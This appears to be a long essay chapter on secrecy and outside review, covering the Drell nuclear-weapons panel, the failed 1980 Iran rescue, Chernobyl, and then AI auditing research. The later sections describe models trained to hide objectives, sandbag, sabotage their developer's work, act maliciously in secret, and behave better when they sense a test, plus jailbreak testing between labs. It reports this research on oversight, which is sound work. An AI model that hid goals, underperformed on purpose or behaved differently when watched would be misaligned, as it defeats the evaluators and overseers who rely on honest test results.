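After the war the government kept nuclear weapon designs secret but allowed competition among the people cleared to know them. In 1952 it opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, as a rival to Los Alamos. Each laboratory's experts understood the other's work and had some incentive to find fault with it. A third laboratory, Sandia, integrated the nuclear explosives into complete weapons.

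Competition reduces the risk that one group's habits will produce a shared blind spot, but the laboratories had the same limits on computing power. Until the late 1980s, they could model accidental warhead detonations in only two dimensions. Computers more than 100 times faster then made realistic three-dimensional calculations possible, which showed that the earlier ones had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed after decades of attention to the problem.

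### What the Drell panel found in 1990

A panel of three physicists reported these findings in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Sidney Drell of Stanford, who chaired the panel, and Charles Townes of Berkeley were longtime government advisers, and John Foster was a former director of Livermore. They had access to classified information, and published most of their report but kept its assessment of individual weapons secret.

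The most troubling case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers. Its warhead lacked a modern system to prevent accidental detonation. A fire during engine start, or another aircraft crashing into the bomber beside the runway, could scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. People inside the programme had repeatedly raised concerns since 1974, but the Air Force still kept armed bombers ready on the ground.

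A remedy had existed for most of that time. Sandia had developed a safer electrical system in 1972, and the first weapons with it entered service in 1977. It contains two switches that keep stray electricity away from the detonators. One closes only after an operator enters a code, and the other only when the weapon moves as it would in flight. In an accident, each has less than one chance in 1,000 of letting current through. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than

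1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which meets a standard that the Defense Department had set in 1968. A third component is designed to break in a fire and disable the weapon before the switches can fail. By the beginning of 1990, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had the system.

The weapons that most needed repair were often old ones that the military expected to replace, so new production took priority. Two earlier panels had criticised the delays. In 1985, one found it "distressing" that modifications had begun only in 1984, although the technical means had been available since 1973.

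Drell's panel also explained why existing reviewers had been ineffective. Two committees examined weapon safety, but their chair was always an officer from the service using the weapon, and most members reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired another committee, and opposing the members who outranked him could damage his career. The Energy Department's senior nuclear weapons post had been vacant or filled only temporarily for more than three years.

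The panel recommended a permanent "red team" for each weapon to search for dangers that its designers had missed. Los Alamos and Livermore would each lead the review of the other's designs. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could serve on its red team, and a team that could not settle a disagreement could go directly to senior officials. In a dispute, the burden of proof would be on the weapon's supporters to show that it was safe.

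### What changed, and who changed it

The SRAM-A's problems became public in the spring of 1990, after the weapons laboratories had urged the Air Force not to load it onto bombers on alert. Internal warnings had failed for 16 years, but in June, within months of the publicity, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced its removal from those bombers.

Publicity was probably not the only reason the missile was grounded. The Cold War was ending, so the military gave up less by grounding it, and the new calculations had made the warnings harder to dismiss. The closed system could also act quickly. The panel praised the rapid modification of some nuclear artillery shells that had a serious safety problem.

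Some of the panel's other concerns lasted longer. In 1983 the Navy had chosen a conventional explosive for the warhead of its new Trident II missile instead of one that is much harder to set off by accident. The safer explosive is heavier, so using it would have meant shortening the missile's range by perhaps 10%, carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or making each warhead a little less powerful. The panel asked for an urgent review, but the Navy kept the original design.

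Overall, though, the stockpile became safer. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group with no reason to flatter the government, concluded in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* later in the 1990s that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, partly because the military had retired older weapons.

Defenders of the secret system could also point out that no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Kidder called that record perfect in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a separate report to Congress. The record is evidence that the designers had prevented the worst failures, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of the SRAM-A, whose danger depended on a kind of crash that might happen only once in decades.

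### Can three cleared experts replace an open community?

Drell, Foster and Townes found little that insiders did not already know, but they added independence from the services that used the weapons, enough expertise to judge between competing claims, and a public report that Congress could act on. They were much better placed than the five experts who reviewed the Skipjack cipher in 1993, because they could examine whole weapons and how crews handled them. Even so, they said the Trident problem needed a broader study than they could carry out.

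Physicists without clearance could hardly have examined a warhead without its design, and publishing the design would have helped any government trying to build one. A few cleared reviewers with full access were probably better at finding flaws in the warheads themselves than thousands of physicists without access would have been.

Cleared outside reviewers tend to come from the same small circle, which is a weakness. Foster chaired another panel on the stockpile a decade later, with Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, among its members. Bruce Tarter, who had directed Livermore, led one in 2007. Such people can still be blunt. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002) wrote of a "disturbing gap" between the government's stated policy on the stockpile and its actions, and Tarter's panel called for more intensive technical reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. nuclear arms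 policy for future is ill-defined, panel says*. But people who have spent their careers designing weapons may all overlook the same things, however candid they are. The outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies could face a similar problem if they all come from the industry they examine.

The public could contribute in a different way, without seeing any designs. To ask why the SRAM-A was still on the runway, newspapers and members of Congress needed to know only that the government's own experts thought it was unsafe, not how its warhead worked.

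## The Iran rescue mission and Chernobyl: two inquiries into secrecy

The Drell panel examined missiles before any of them had caused a disaster. Most inquiries into secret work come after a failure, when investigators can ask which fact would have prevented it and who already knew that fact. American officers asked this in 1980 about a failed hostage rescue in Iran. About a decade later, Soviet and international experts did the same for the Chernobyl reactor.

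### The flight to Desert One

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. On the evening of 24 April 1980, after more than five months of secret preparation, eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* for Desert One, a refuelling site in the Iranian desert nearly 600 nautical miles away. Transport planes carried the rescue troops there by another route. One helicopter crew got a warning of rotor blade damage, landed and abandoned the aircraft. The rest flew into clouds of dust, where a second helicopter lost some of its instruments and turned back. A third reached Desert One with a hydraulic leak that nobody could repair in time. The plan required six working helicopters and only five remained, so the commander called off the mission with President Carter's agreement. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of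 the transport planes, killing eight men.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, asked six senior officers to examine the mission in order to improve later ones. Admiral James Holloway, a former head of the Navy, chaired the group. None of the six had known about the mission beforehand. They could question anyone in the Defense Department. Their findings appeared that August in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980).

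### Planners who reviewed their own plan

Early on, the planners considered asking a few people with experience of such raids to review the plan as it developed. They decided against it because every extra person might leak the plan. As a result, Holloway's group wrote, the planners "reviewed and critiqued their own product". The Joint Chiefs heard three briefings, but without the staff who normally scrutinize plans for them. As far as the group could discover, nobody issued a written version of the final plan, so the chiefs could not study one in their own offices.

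The Iran mission had no guide planes, which an outsider might have suggested. In 1970, transport planes with better navigation equipment had guided American helicopters to the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam. The planners of the Iran mission expected clear weather and did not consider doing the same. Odom, in *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, called the absence of guide planes "wholly inexcusable". Leroy Manor, the retired general who had commanded the Son Tay raid, learned of the Iran mission only after it had failed. He then served in Holloway's group, which concluded that guide planes would most likely have brought the second helicopter to Desert One and allowed the mission to continue.

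Others in the task force had information about the dust by December 1979, and the plan's weather annex eventually listed how often dust occurred, by place and month. Pilots and forecasters normally talk to each other, but the task force kept them apart for secrecy, much as Groves had kept workers apart at Oak Ridge. An intelligence officer carried weather information to the pilots instead. The helicopter pilots told Holloway's group that nobody had warned them about the dust, and the transport pilots had not known about it either.

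The pilot who turned back was about 25 minutes from clear air. The crew of the leading transport plane knew that the weather at Desert One was good, but strict limits on radio use kept them from telling him. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known, which would have given the mission a sixth helicopter.

Secrecy also weakened the plan by keeping the helicopter force small, even though no one had overlooked the risk. Everyone knew that helicopters break down, but a larger force was easier to detect. The group thought that planners without this worry would have asked for at least ten helicopters, and found that only secrecy prevented the launch of 11. Three of the eight dropped out that night. If each helicopter had an independent three-in-eight chance of dropping out, at least six would remain 37% of the time from a force of eight, and 81% of the time from a force of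 11. One night is too little evidence for a reliable breakdown rate, and dust can stop several helicopters at once, but the difference is large.

### Why Holloway's group still wanted secrecy

The group wrote that "success was totally dependent upon maintaining secrecy," because the troops had to surprise the captors before they could kill or move the hostages. It did not conclude that the mission should have been more open in general. The secrecy had also worked, since Iran did not discover the operation until the Americans had left. The group said its most controversial issue was whether there had been too much secrecy, and it acknowledged that its criticisms benefited from hindsight.

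It recommended a permanent panel of five to seven officers with security clearances. In a crisis, several of them would review the plan but take no part in writing it. Panel members would serve at most three years, to keep the panel's viewpoint fresh. The group thought most of its proposed changes would have been safe if the task force had decided carefully who needed to know what, instead of telling everyone as little as possible.

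The members of such a panel could still share a blind spot. In its analysis, the group suggested including reviewers from outside the military, such as a retired CIA officer, but its formal recommendation mentioned only high-ranking officers.

### What else went wrong in Iran

Haste was partly to blame. The task force started from nothing and had to be ready for an immediate attempt throughout the winter, so it trained in overlapping bursts of two or three weeks. Equipment also mattered. No reviewer could have prevented the hydraulic leak, although a larger force could have continued despite it. The blade warning was a less certain reason to abandon a helicopter. Crews had flown this model for more than 38,000 hours without anyone finding a crack in the part concerned. The same warning had come up in training, but nobody had researched it for the pilots. The group thought the staff of an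 established squadron might have done so.

Odom, an Army officer at the White House, read the full classified findings. He agreed that secrecy had worsened most of the other major problems, but he also blamed rivalry between the services and an unclear chain of command. For example, a Marine colonel believed he was in charge of the helicopters, though nobody had appointed him. Odom thought the group had softened its judgments to avoid assigning blame openly. Its criticism of secrecy reflected mainly on the task force's commander. Criticizing service rivalry would have meant criticizing the chiefs who had ordered the inquiry.

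Secrecy is still the best explanation for the missing review, because the planners considered one and rejected it to preserve secrecy. It is a weaker explanation for the mission's failure. Even with a sixth helicopter, the force would have been well behind schedule with no spare. The group thought continuing under those conditions might have led to a worse disaster.

### How the Chernobyl reactor could gain power

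The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type built only in the Soviet Union. In 1992, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, published a detailed account of the reactor's faults. *The Chernobyl Accident*, or INSAG-7, included the findings of a 1991 Soviet commission.

An RBMK produces heat by splitting uranium with slow neutrons. Blocks of graphite slow the neutrons, and water flowing through tubes carries away the heat. Boiling could strengthen the reaction in four steps:

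1. Water absorbs some neutrons that would otherwise split uranium.
2. When the water boils, steam replaces some of it and absorbs far fewer neutrons.
3. The graphite keeps slowing neutrons, so the extra ones split more uranium.
4. The extra heat boils more water, and the cycle repeats.

In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction. In an RBMK, losing all the water weakened the reaction only when the fuel was fresh. With fuel of the usual mixed age, it strengthened the reaction by four to five times the amount needed to make power rise too fast to control. Other effects kept this in check during normal operation, but not at the low power at which the reactor was running before the explosion.

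The second fault was in the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Most had graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so power rose there before the absorber reached it.

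This did little harm if enough rods were already partly inserted, but with nearly all of them out, an emergency shutdown could raise the power of the whole reactor. According to later calculations, if the rods still in the core had the absorbing power of only seven full rods, a shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

On the night of the accident, the crew was testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed to a stop. They had planned to start at 700 megawatts of heat, but power fell almost to zero and they raised it only to 200. By then the control rods in the core were equivalent to about eight fully inserted rods, although the rules required at least 15. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button. Investigators never established why. Power alarms went off three seconds later, and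 within nine seconds instruments detected a burst fuel channel. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive but could not be certain what started the surge.

### What Leningrad and Ignalina had already revealed

The first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, had an accident in November 1975 that released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The Soviet commission later found this unconvincing, because documents from 1976 showed that specialists were worried about the reactor's design. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, had asked for an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the effect of boiling, but nobody installed one until after Chernobyl. The ministry did not tell the managers of other RBMK plants the real causes of the accident, though those managers had the most to learn from them. AI companies with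 similar systems could likewise learn from one another's incidents.

Engineers discovered the rod effect in late 1983, during startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's reactor 4, which later exploded. The test teams proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many of them operators could withdraw completely. The Kurchatov Institute warned that a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations".

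In 1984 the chief design organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to restrict the withdrawal of control rods. It never imposed the restriction, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Many who knew of the problem seem to have believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. According to the Soviet commission, the proposed limit was also inadequate, since it would still have let operators leave far too little absorbing material in the core.

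The warning had therefore reached the plants, but the operators at the controls did not know about it. Their instructions treated the 15-rod minimum as a way to keep power even across the core, and did not mention that the shutdown system depended on it. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

### How the account of 1986 changed

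Soviet scientists told the IAEA in Vienna in August 1986 that an extremely unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators had caused the accident. They did not mention the fault in the rods. But in early May V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, had written to his director and then to the country's leaders that the design was at fault.

The IAEA's advisers found the official explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives. They relied on it in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear spokesmen, who wanted to reassure people that such an accident could not happen in their own countries, also endorsed the emphasis on human error.

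But the Soviet delegation had also released data on the rods' positions and the distribution of power in the core. Some analysts found that boiling alone did not easily reproduce the surge, so they looked for another cause. Western researchers were apparently the first to suggest the rod effect publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it at a conference in 1987. Outsiders with incomplete data took about a year to work out a flaw that the designers had known about since 1983. But the outsiders already knew that something had gone badly wrong, which made the flaw much easier to find.

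In 1992 the IAEA's advisers withdrew or weakened several of the charges against the operators:

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They broke a rule against running below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed |
| They disabled the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
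| They left too little absorbing material in the core | True, but they did not know how dangerous it was |

The advisers still called some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", especially the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. But they now gave more weight to the design, and to the organisations that had known about its faults and left them in place.

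### How much of Chernobyl was secrecy?

The IAEA's advisers listed poor exchange of safety information among the causes of the Chernobyl accident, along with weak regulation, pressure to produce electricity and a general neglect of safety. The clearest case of deliberate concealment is the account given at Vienna, and the handling of the Leningrad accident was likely another. The 1984 warning seems to have been neglected rather than concealed, since the designers did send it to the plants.

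Production pressure helps to explain why the reactor had these faults. Its designers wanted to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel, which strengthened the boiling effect. They also avoided sudden shutdowns because the electricity grid depended heavily on the plants. Poor computers made it hard for them to calculate how dangerous the reactor could become. The regulator could not force changes, because until 1984 the nuclear safety committee belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

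None of this prevented anyone from telling the operators what the tests had found. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced measures that included keeping most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core and raising the minimum from 15 rods to 30. They could have taken both precautions in 1984. But a warning might not have been enough. The plant's staff had run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for several hours the day before the explosion, in violation of rules they knew.

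The two disasters call for different remedies. Nobody outside the planning group examined the Iran plan, and a few experienced reviewers might have noticed the lack of guide planes. At Chernobyl, specialists had already found the flaw, and a second team of experts would mostly have found the same one. The plant needed someone who could make sure the warning reached the control room and keep the reactor shut down until the designers had dealt with the flaw. Similarly, forecasters knew about the dust over Iran, but that knowledge did not reach the pilots.

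### Why two failures cannot give a failure rate

Governments investigate disasters much more often than successes, so the secret projects that inquiries examine are a biased sample. Israeli commandos rescued most of the hostages at Entebbe in 1976, and West German police rescued those at Mogadishu in 1977. Both rescues were secret, and their planners had days rather than months. They were simpler than the Iran mission because the rescuers could fly directly to an airport, but they show that secret plans can succeed without lengthy outside review.

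If 90% of failed secret operations had no independent review, but 90% of successful ones had none either, the lack of review would not help explain the failures. To find out whether secrecy makes failure more likely, researchers would need to count the successes and failures of both secret projects and similar open ones, which secrecy makes difficult.

Warnings also get lost in more open systems. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants. The company had not done so by March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after much the same sequence of events.

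Looking only at successes is also misleading. Representatives of the Kurchatov Institute later said that years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced Soviet engineers that correct instructions guaranteed safety. If they were counting submarine reactors, that record was false. In August 1985, eight months before Chernobyl, a submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten men, and the Soviet government kept the accident secret.

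## Auditing experiments on AI models and the effect of access

Researchers can avoid the bias of studying only disasters by planting a flaw and counting how often reviewers find it. Software engineers did this when they put faults into a railway document. Since 2025, AI researchers have done it with language models, varying what the reviewers can see.

### How a flaw in a model differs from a bug

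A programmer who carefully read the right lines of OpenSSL's code could see the mistake behind Heartbleed. But nobody writes a language model's behavior line by line. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs score well, and a harmful tendency can arise without anyone choosing it. A reviewer who has the weights still needs special tools to learn anything from them.

The tendency may also appear only in rare situations. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's researchers reported in January 2024 that they had trained models to act maliciously in secret, and that some of the deception remained after their best efforts to train it away.

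A model can also detect differences between test prompts and real ones, and may then behave better in tests than in ordinary use. It may do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

### The hidden-objective game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an auditing game. In such a game, one team gives a model a flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

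The flaw involved reward models, which are programs that score a language model's outputs during training. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that reward models give high scores to certain odd behaviors, then rewarded it for some of those behaviors. The model began to do whatever the documents said would score well, including things it had never been rewarded for. Further training taught it to hide this objective. A user would have noticed only scattered quirks, and a team had to work out what connected them.

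Four teams had three days each. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only black-box access. The first three teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can understand. All three found the objective, and the black-box team did not.

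The auditing game showed that people can uncover a hidden objective within days, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of access. The three teams with more access succeeded, and the black-box team failed. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the black-box team. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level, and one failure is very weak evidence of how often black-box teams would fail.

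The winners also had both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show how much each helped. The data may have been unusually helpful because it included documents describing the preferences that the model exploited, and such documents may not exist for a flaw that arises by accident.

### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start each run without that knowledge. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that played the same game using chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. In one run, the audited model's internal activity led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

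The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. The interpretability and data-search tools were key to winning, which supports the view that deeper access had helped the human teams.

The detection formula gives just four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, a 43% chance of at least one success. Pooling many agents therefore helped less than it would have if their attempts had been independent. The agents may have fixated on the same wrong ideas, or the process that combined their reports may have missed the right answer. Both success rates may also be too high, because Anthropic used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

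Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had planted in test models. A commenter on the post objected that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous ones, doing poor research on purpose and faking solutions to programming tests.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. These included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and skepticism about AI regulation. Combining two methods of planting each behavior with two methods of training the model not to confess it produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final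 guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of another auditing program's tests | Black-box | 30.9% |
| A helper model that chooses the opening words of replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes plain text for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
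| Control over internal activity, to make the target more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, though they need more control over the model than an ordinary chat window gives. They worked because the helper model tried many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used that option.

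White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because the models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

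These results conflict with the game of March 2025 less than they seem to. None of the tools let the agent search the training data, which had been important in that game. The agent also made poor use of what it saw. When it investigated a model that faked solutions to programming tests, the internal evidence pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. A human specialist or a stronger model might have got more out of the same tools. Still, deeper access clearly does not automatically help every reviewer.

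The averages also don't show how well different tools complemented one another. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the agent detected one version of the bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. But when the agent got that model to write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. As Littlewood and colleagues had shown for software, a second method is most useful when it is good at finding what the first one misses.

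On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models had learned their behavior from examples rather than documents and had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of the planted flaws most resemble those that real training produces by accident.

### Auditors who suspect the wrong model

A fair test of auditors needs some harmless models, because an auditor who flagged every model would catch every flawed one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included them, run mainly by the British government's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed. Some models also had harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to distract the auditors.

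The auditing team had three or four members. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and access to the models' weights, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they reported being confident about deploying was a sandbagger. They relied mostly on reading outputs and trying different prompts. Relying on their tools for detecting deception in a model's internal activity would have led to somewhat better answers, but the tools also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them.

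In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training the supposedly trustworthy model on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the auditors recognised it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one harmless model but became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, so their final score was two out of five, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

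The team ran out of time to try this kind of training on every model and task. Taylor and colleagues think doing so would probably have corrected two of the three remaining errors. In their later analysis, training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it is more useful for removing sandbagging than for proving that it was there.

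The game had only one auditing team and a few models, so it cannot provide a reliable detection rate. The flaws may also have been unusually hard to find, because people had designed them to fool auditors. But the auditors had the weights from the start, and permission to train the models helped them most. More time would probably have helped too.

Auditors did much better when the model did not conceal its sabotage. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who normally reviews the company's models before release had two hours to judge the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

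Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the agent's own reports and average scores. Its records of individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of a goal to sabotage Anthropic. This evidence was lost in averages and summaries of thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behavior. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

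He and the agent also had an insider's advantage. The models committed sabotage mainly in tasks that looked like Anthropic's internal work, and Treutlein and colleagues found that, without data from such tasks, it would be hard to distinguish these models from harmless ones. An outside evaluator who had the full weights but didn't know how the company uses its model might therefore never write a prompt that triggers the flaw.

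### Levels of access for outside evaluators

"Access" thus covers several things that a company can grant separately. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
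|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and train the model on their own data | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect all internal activity and train the model in any way | Comprehensive | A decision to release the model depends on the evaluation |

This version of black-box access gives evaluators more than an ordinary customer gets. It can include the model's written reasoning, a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off safety filters. These help an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or only refuses to.

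Minimal information might include the instructions a company gives its deployed model and a list of its safeguards. Comprehensive information adds full reports of internal tests and a detailed breakdown of the training data. The training technique that worked best in the sandbagging game would be possible at AL2, so a company could let evaluators use it without giving them full access.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but seldom long enough to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period can delay a release, and the company may change the model so much in the meantime that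 the results no longer apply.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that giving evaluators more access creates security risks. Detailed outputs can reveal a model's size and design, and access to its internal activity may let someone reconstruct parts of it, possibly even the weights. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another. Evaluators' records of successful attacks on the safeguards would be valuable to a thief.

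The paper's proposed protections include keeping the weights on the company's servers, logging everything evaluators do, using temporary accounts, and inspecting the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Other industries use such measures routinely, but the stakes are higher if a stolen model can help people commit serious crimes. The paper does not test how well the protections would work for AI. Some technical tools for analysing a model without exposing it are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use, and supervising evaluators takes up security staff's time.

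### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that black-box tests are losing value because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of secretly breaking rules rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning where it was absent lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which customers can't do.

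A model's written reasoning may also leave out information an evaluator needs. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its internal activity found signs of unmentioned awareness 6.5% of the time. An evaluator who could read only the reasoning would miss most of these cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, some kinds of misbehavior increased.

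Apollo, which has a professional interest in deeper access, wants outside evaluators to have any kind of access that a company's own evaluators rely on, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or can do equally good work without it. Anthropic's experiments support this demand because they revealed misbehavior that ordinary tests had understated, but they also show that a closed company can use such methods on its own. Apollo responds only briefly to the security objections, saying that sensitive tests could take place in isolated environments and that researchers still have to work out the details.

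AuditBench is a reason not to expect too much of white-box tools in general. But its agent was looking for behaviors that often appeared in ordinary conversation, whereas Apollo is concerned with behavior that disappears during tests. White-box tools may be necessary for finding that kind of behavior, even if they do little to help find the kind in AuditBench.

### Two rivals test each other's models

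In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models to find problems that the developer's own tests might have missed (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). The arrangement resembled what the Drell panel had wanted for Los Alamos and Livermore, but with much less access. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025).

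OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models did well at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3.
- **Jailbreaks.** These are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models resisted them less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared after allowing for errors by the automatic grader.
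- **False statements.** The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided many false statements but made them less useful. OpenAI's two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, refused less often and made up more answers.
- **Scheming.** Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deceptive behavior. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for excessive flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic was worried about misuse of two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some degree of flattery in every model except o3. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini broadly in line with its own models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint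 alignment tests* (2025) also listed o4-mini among the models that more readily helped with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned.

OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found in the exercise generally matched problems it was already working on, and that Anthropic's good results for OpenAI's reasoning models agreed with its own. This could mean that OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed little, or that the two companies' tests miss the same problems. Staff at both companies had similar training and worked mainly with prompts and outputs. Either explanation would be unsurprising given how often different companies' models make the same mistakes.

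Anthropic ran some tests that OpenAI had not emphasised, including tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behavior. OpenAI valued these as a check on whether its models behaved well in less conventional situations. But a rival's tests can also fit a model poorly. In some tests of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had written to expose weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledged that the Claude models might have other weaknesses that these conversations did not touch. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence of safety, and testers would have needed time to adapt their attacks to find Claude's own flaws.

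OpenAI called the exercise the first major one of its kind between AI laboratories. All the models were already available to the public, so it could not stop a dangerous release, and anyone with an account could have run many of the same tests. The companies contributed private test methods and a willingness to publish results about a rival. To measure how much a second laboratory adds, each company would have to list the flaws it already knew about before the two exchanged results. Nielsen and Landauer's method could then use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many flaws both had missed, though shared blind spots would make that estimate too low.

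## From a few chosen testers to the public: how AI releases exposed flaws

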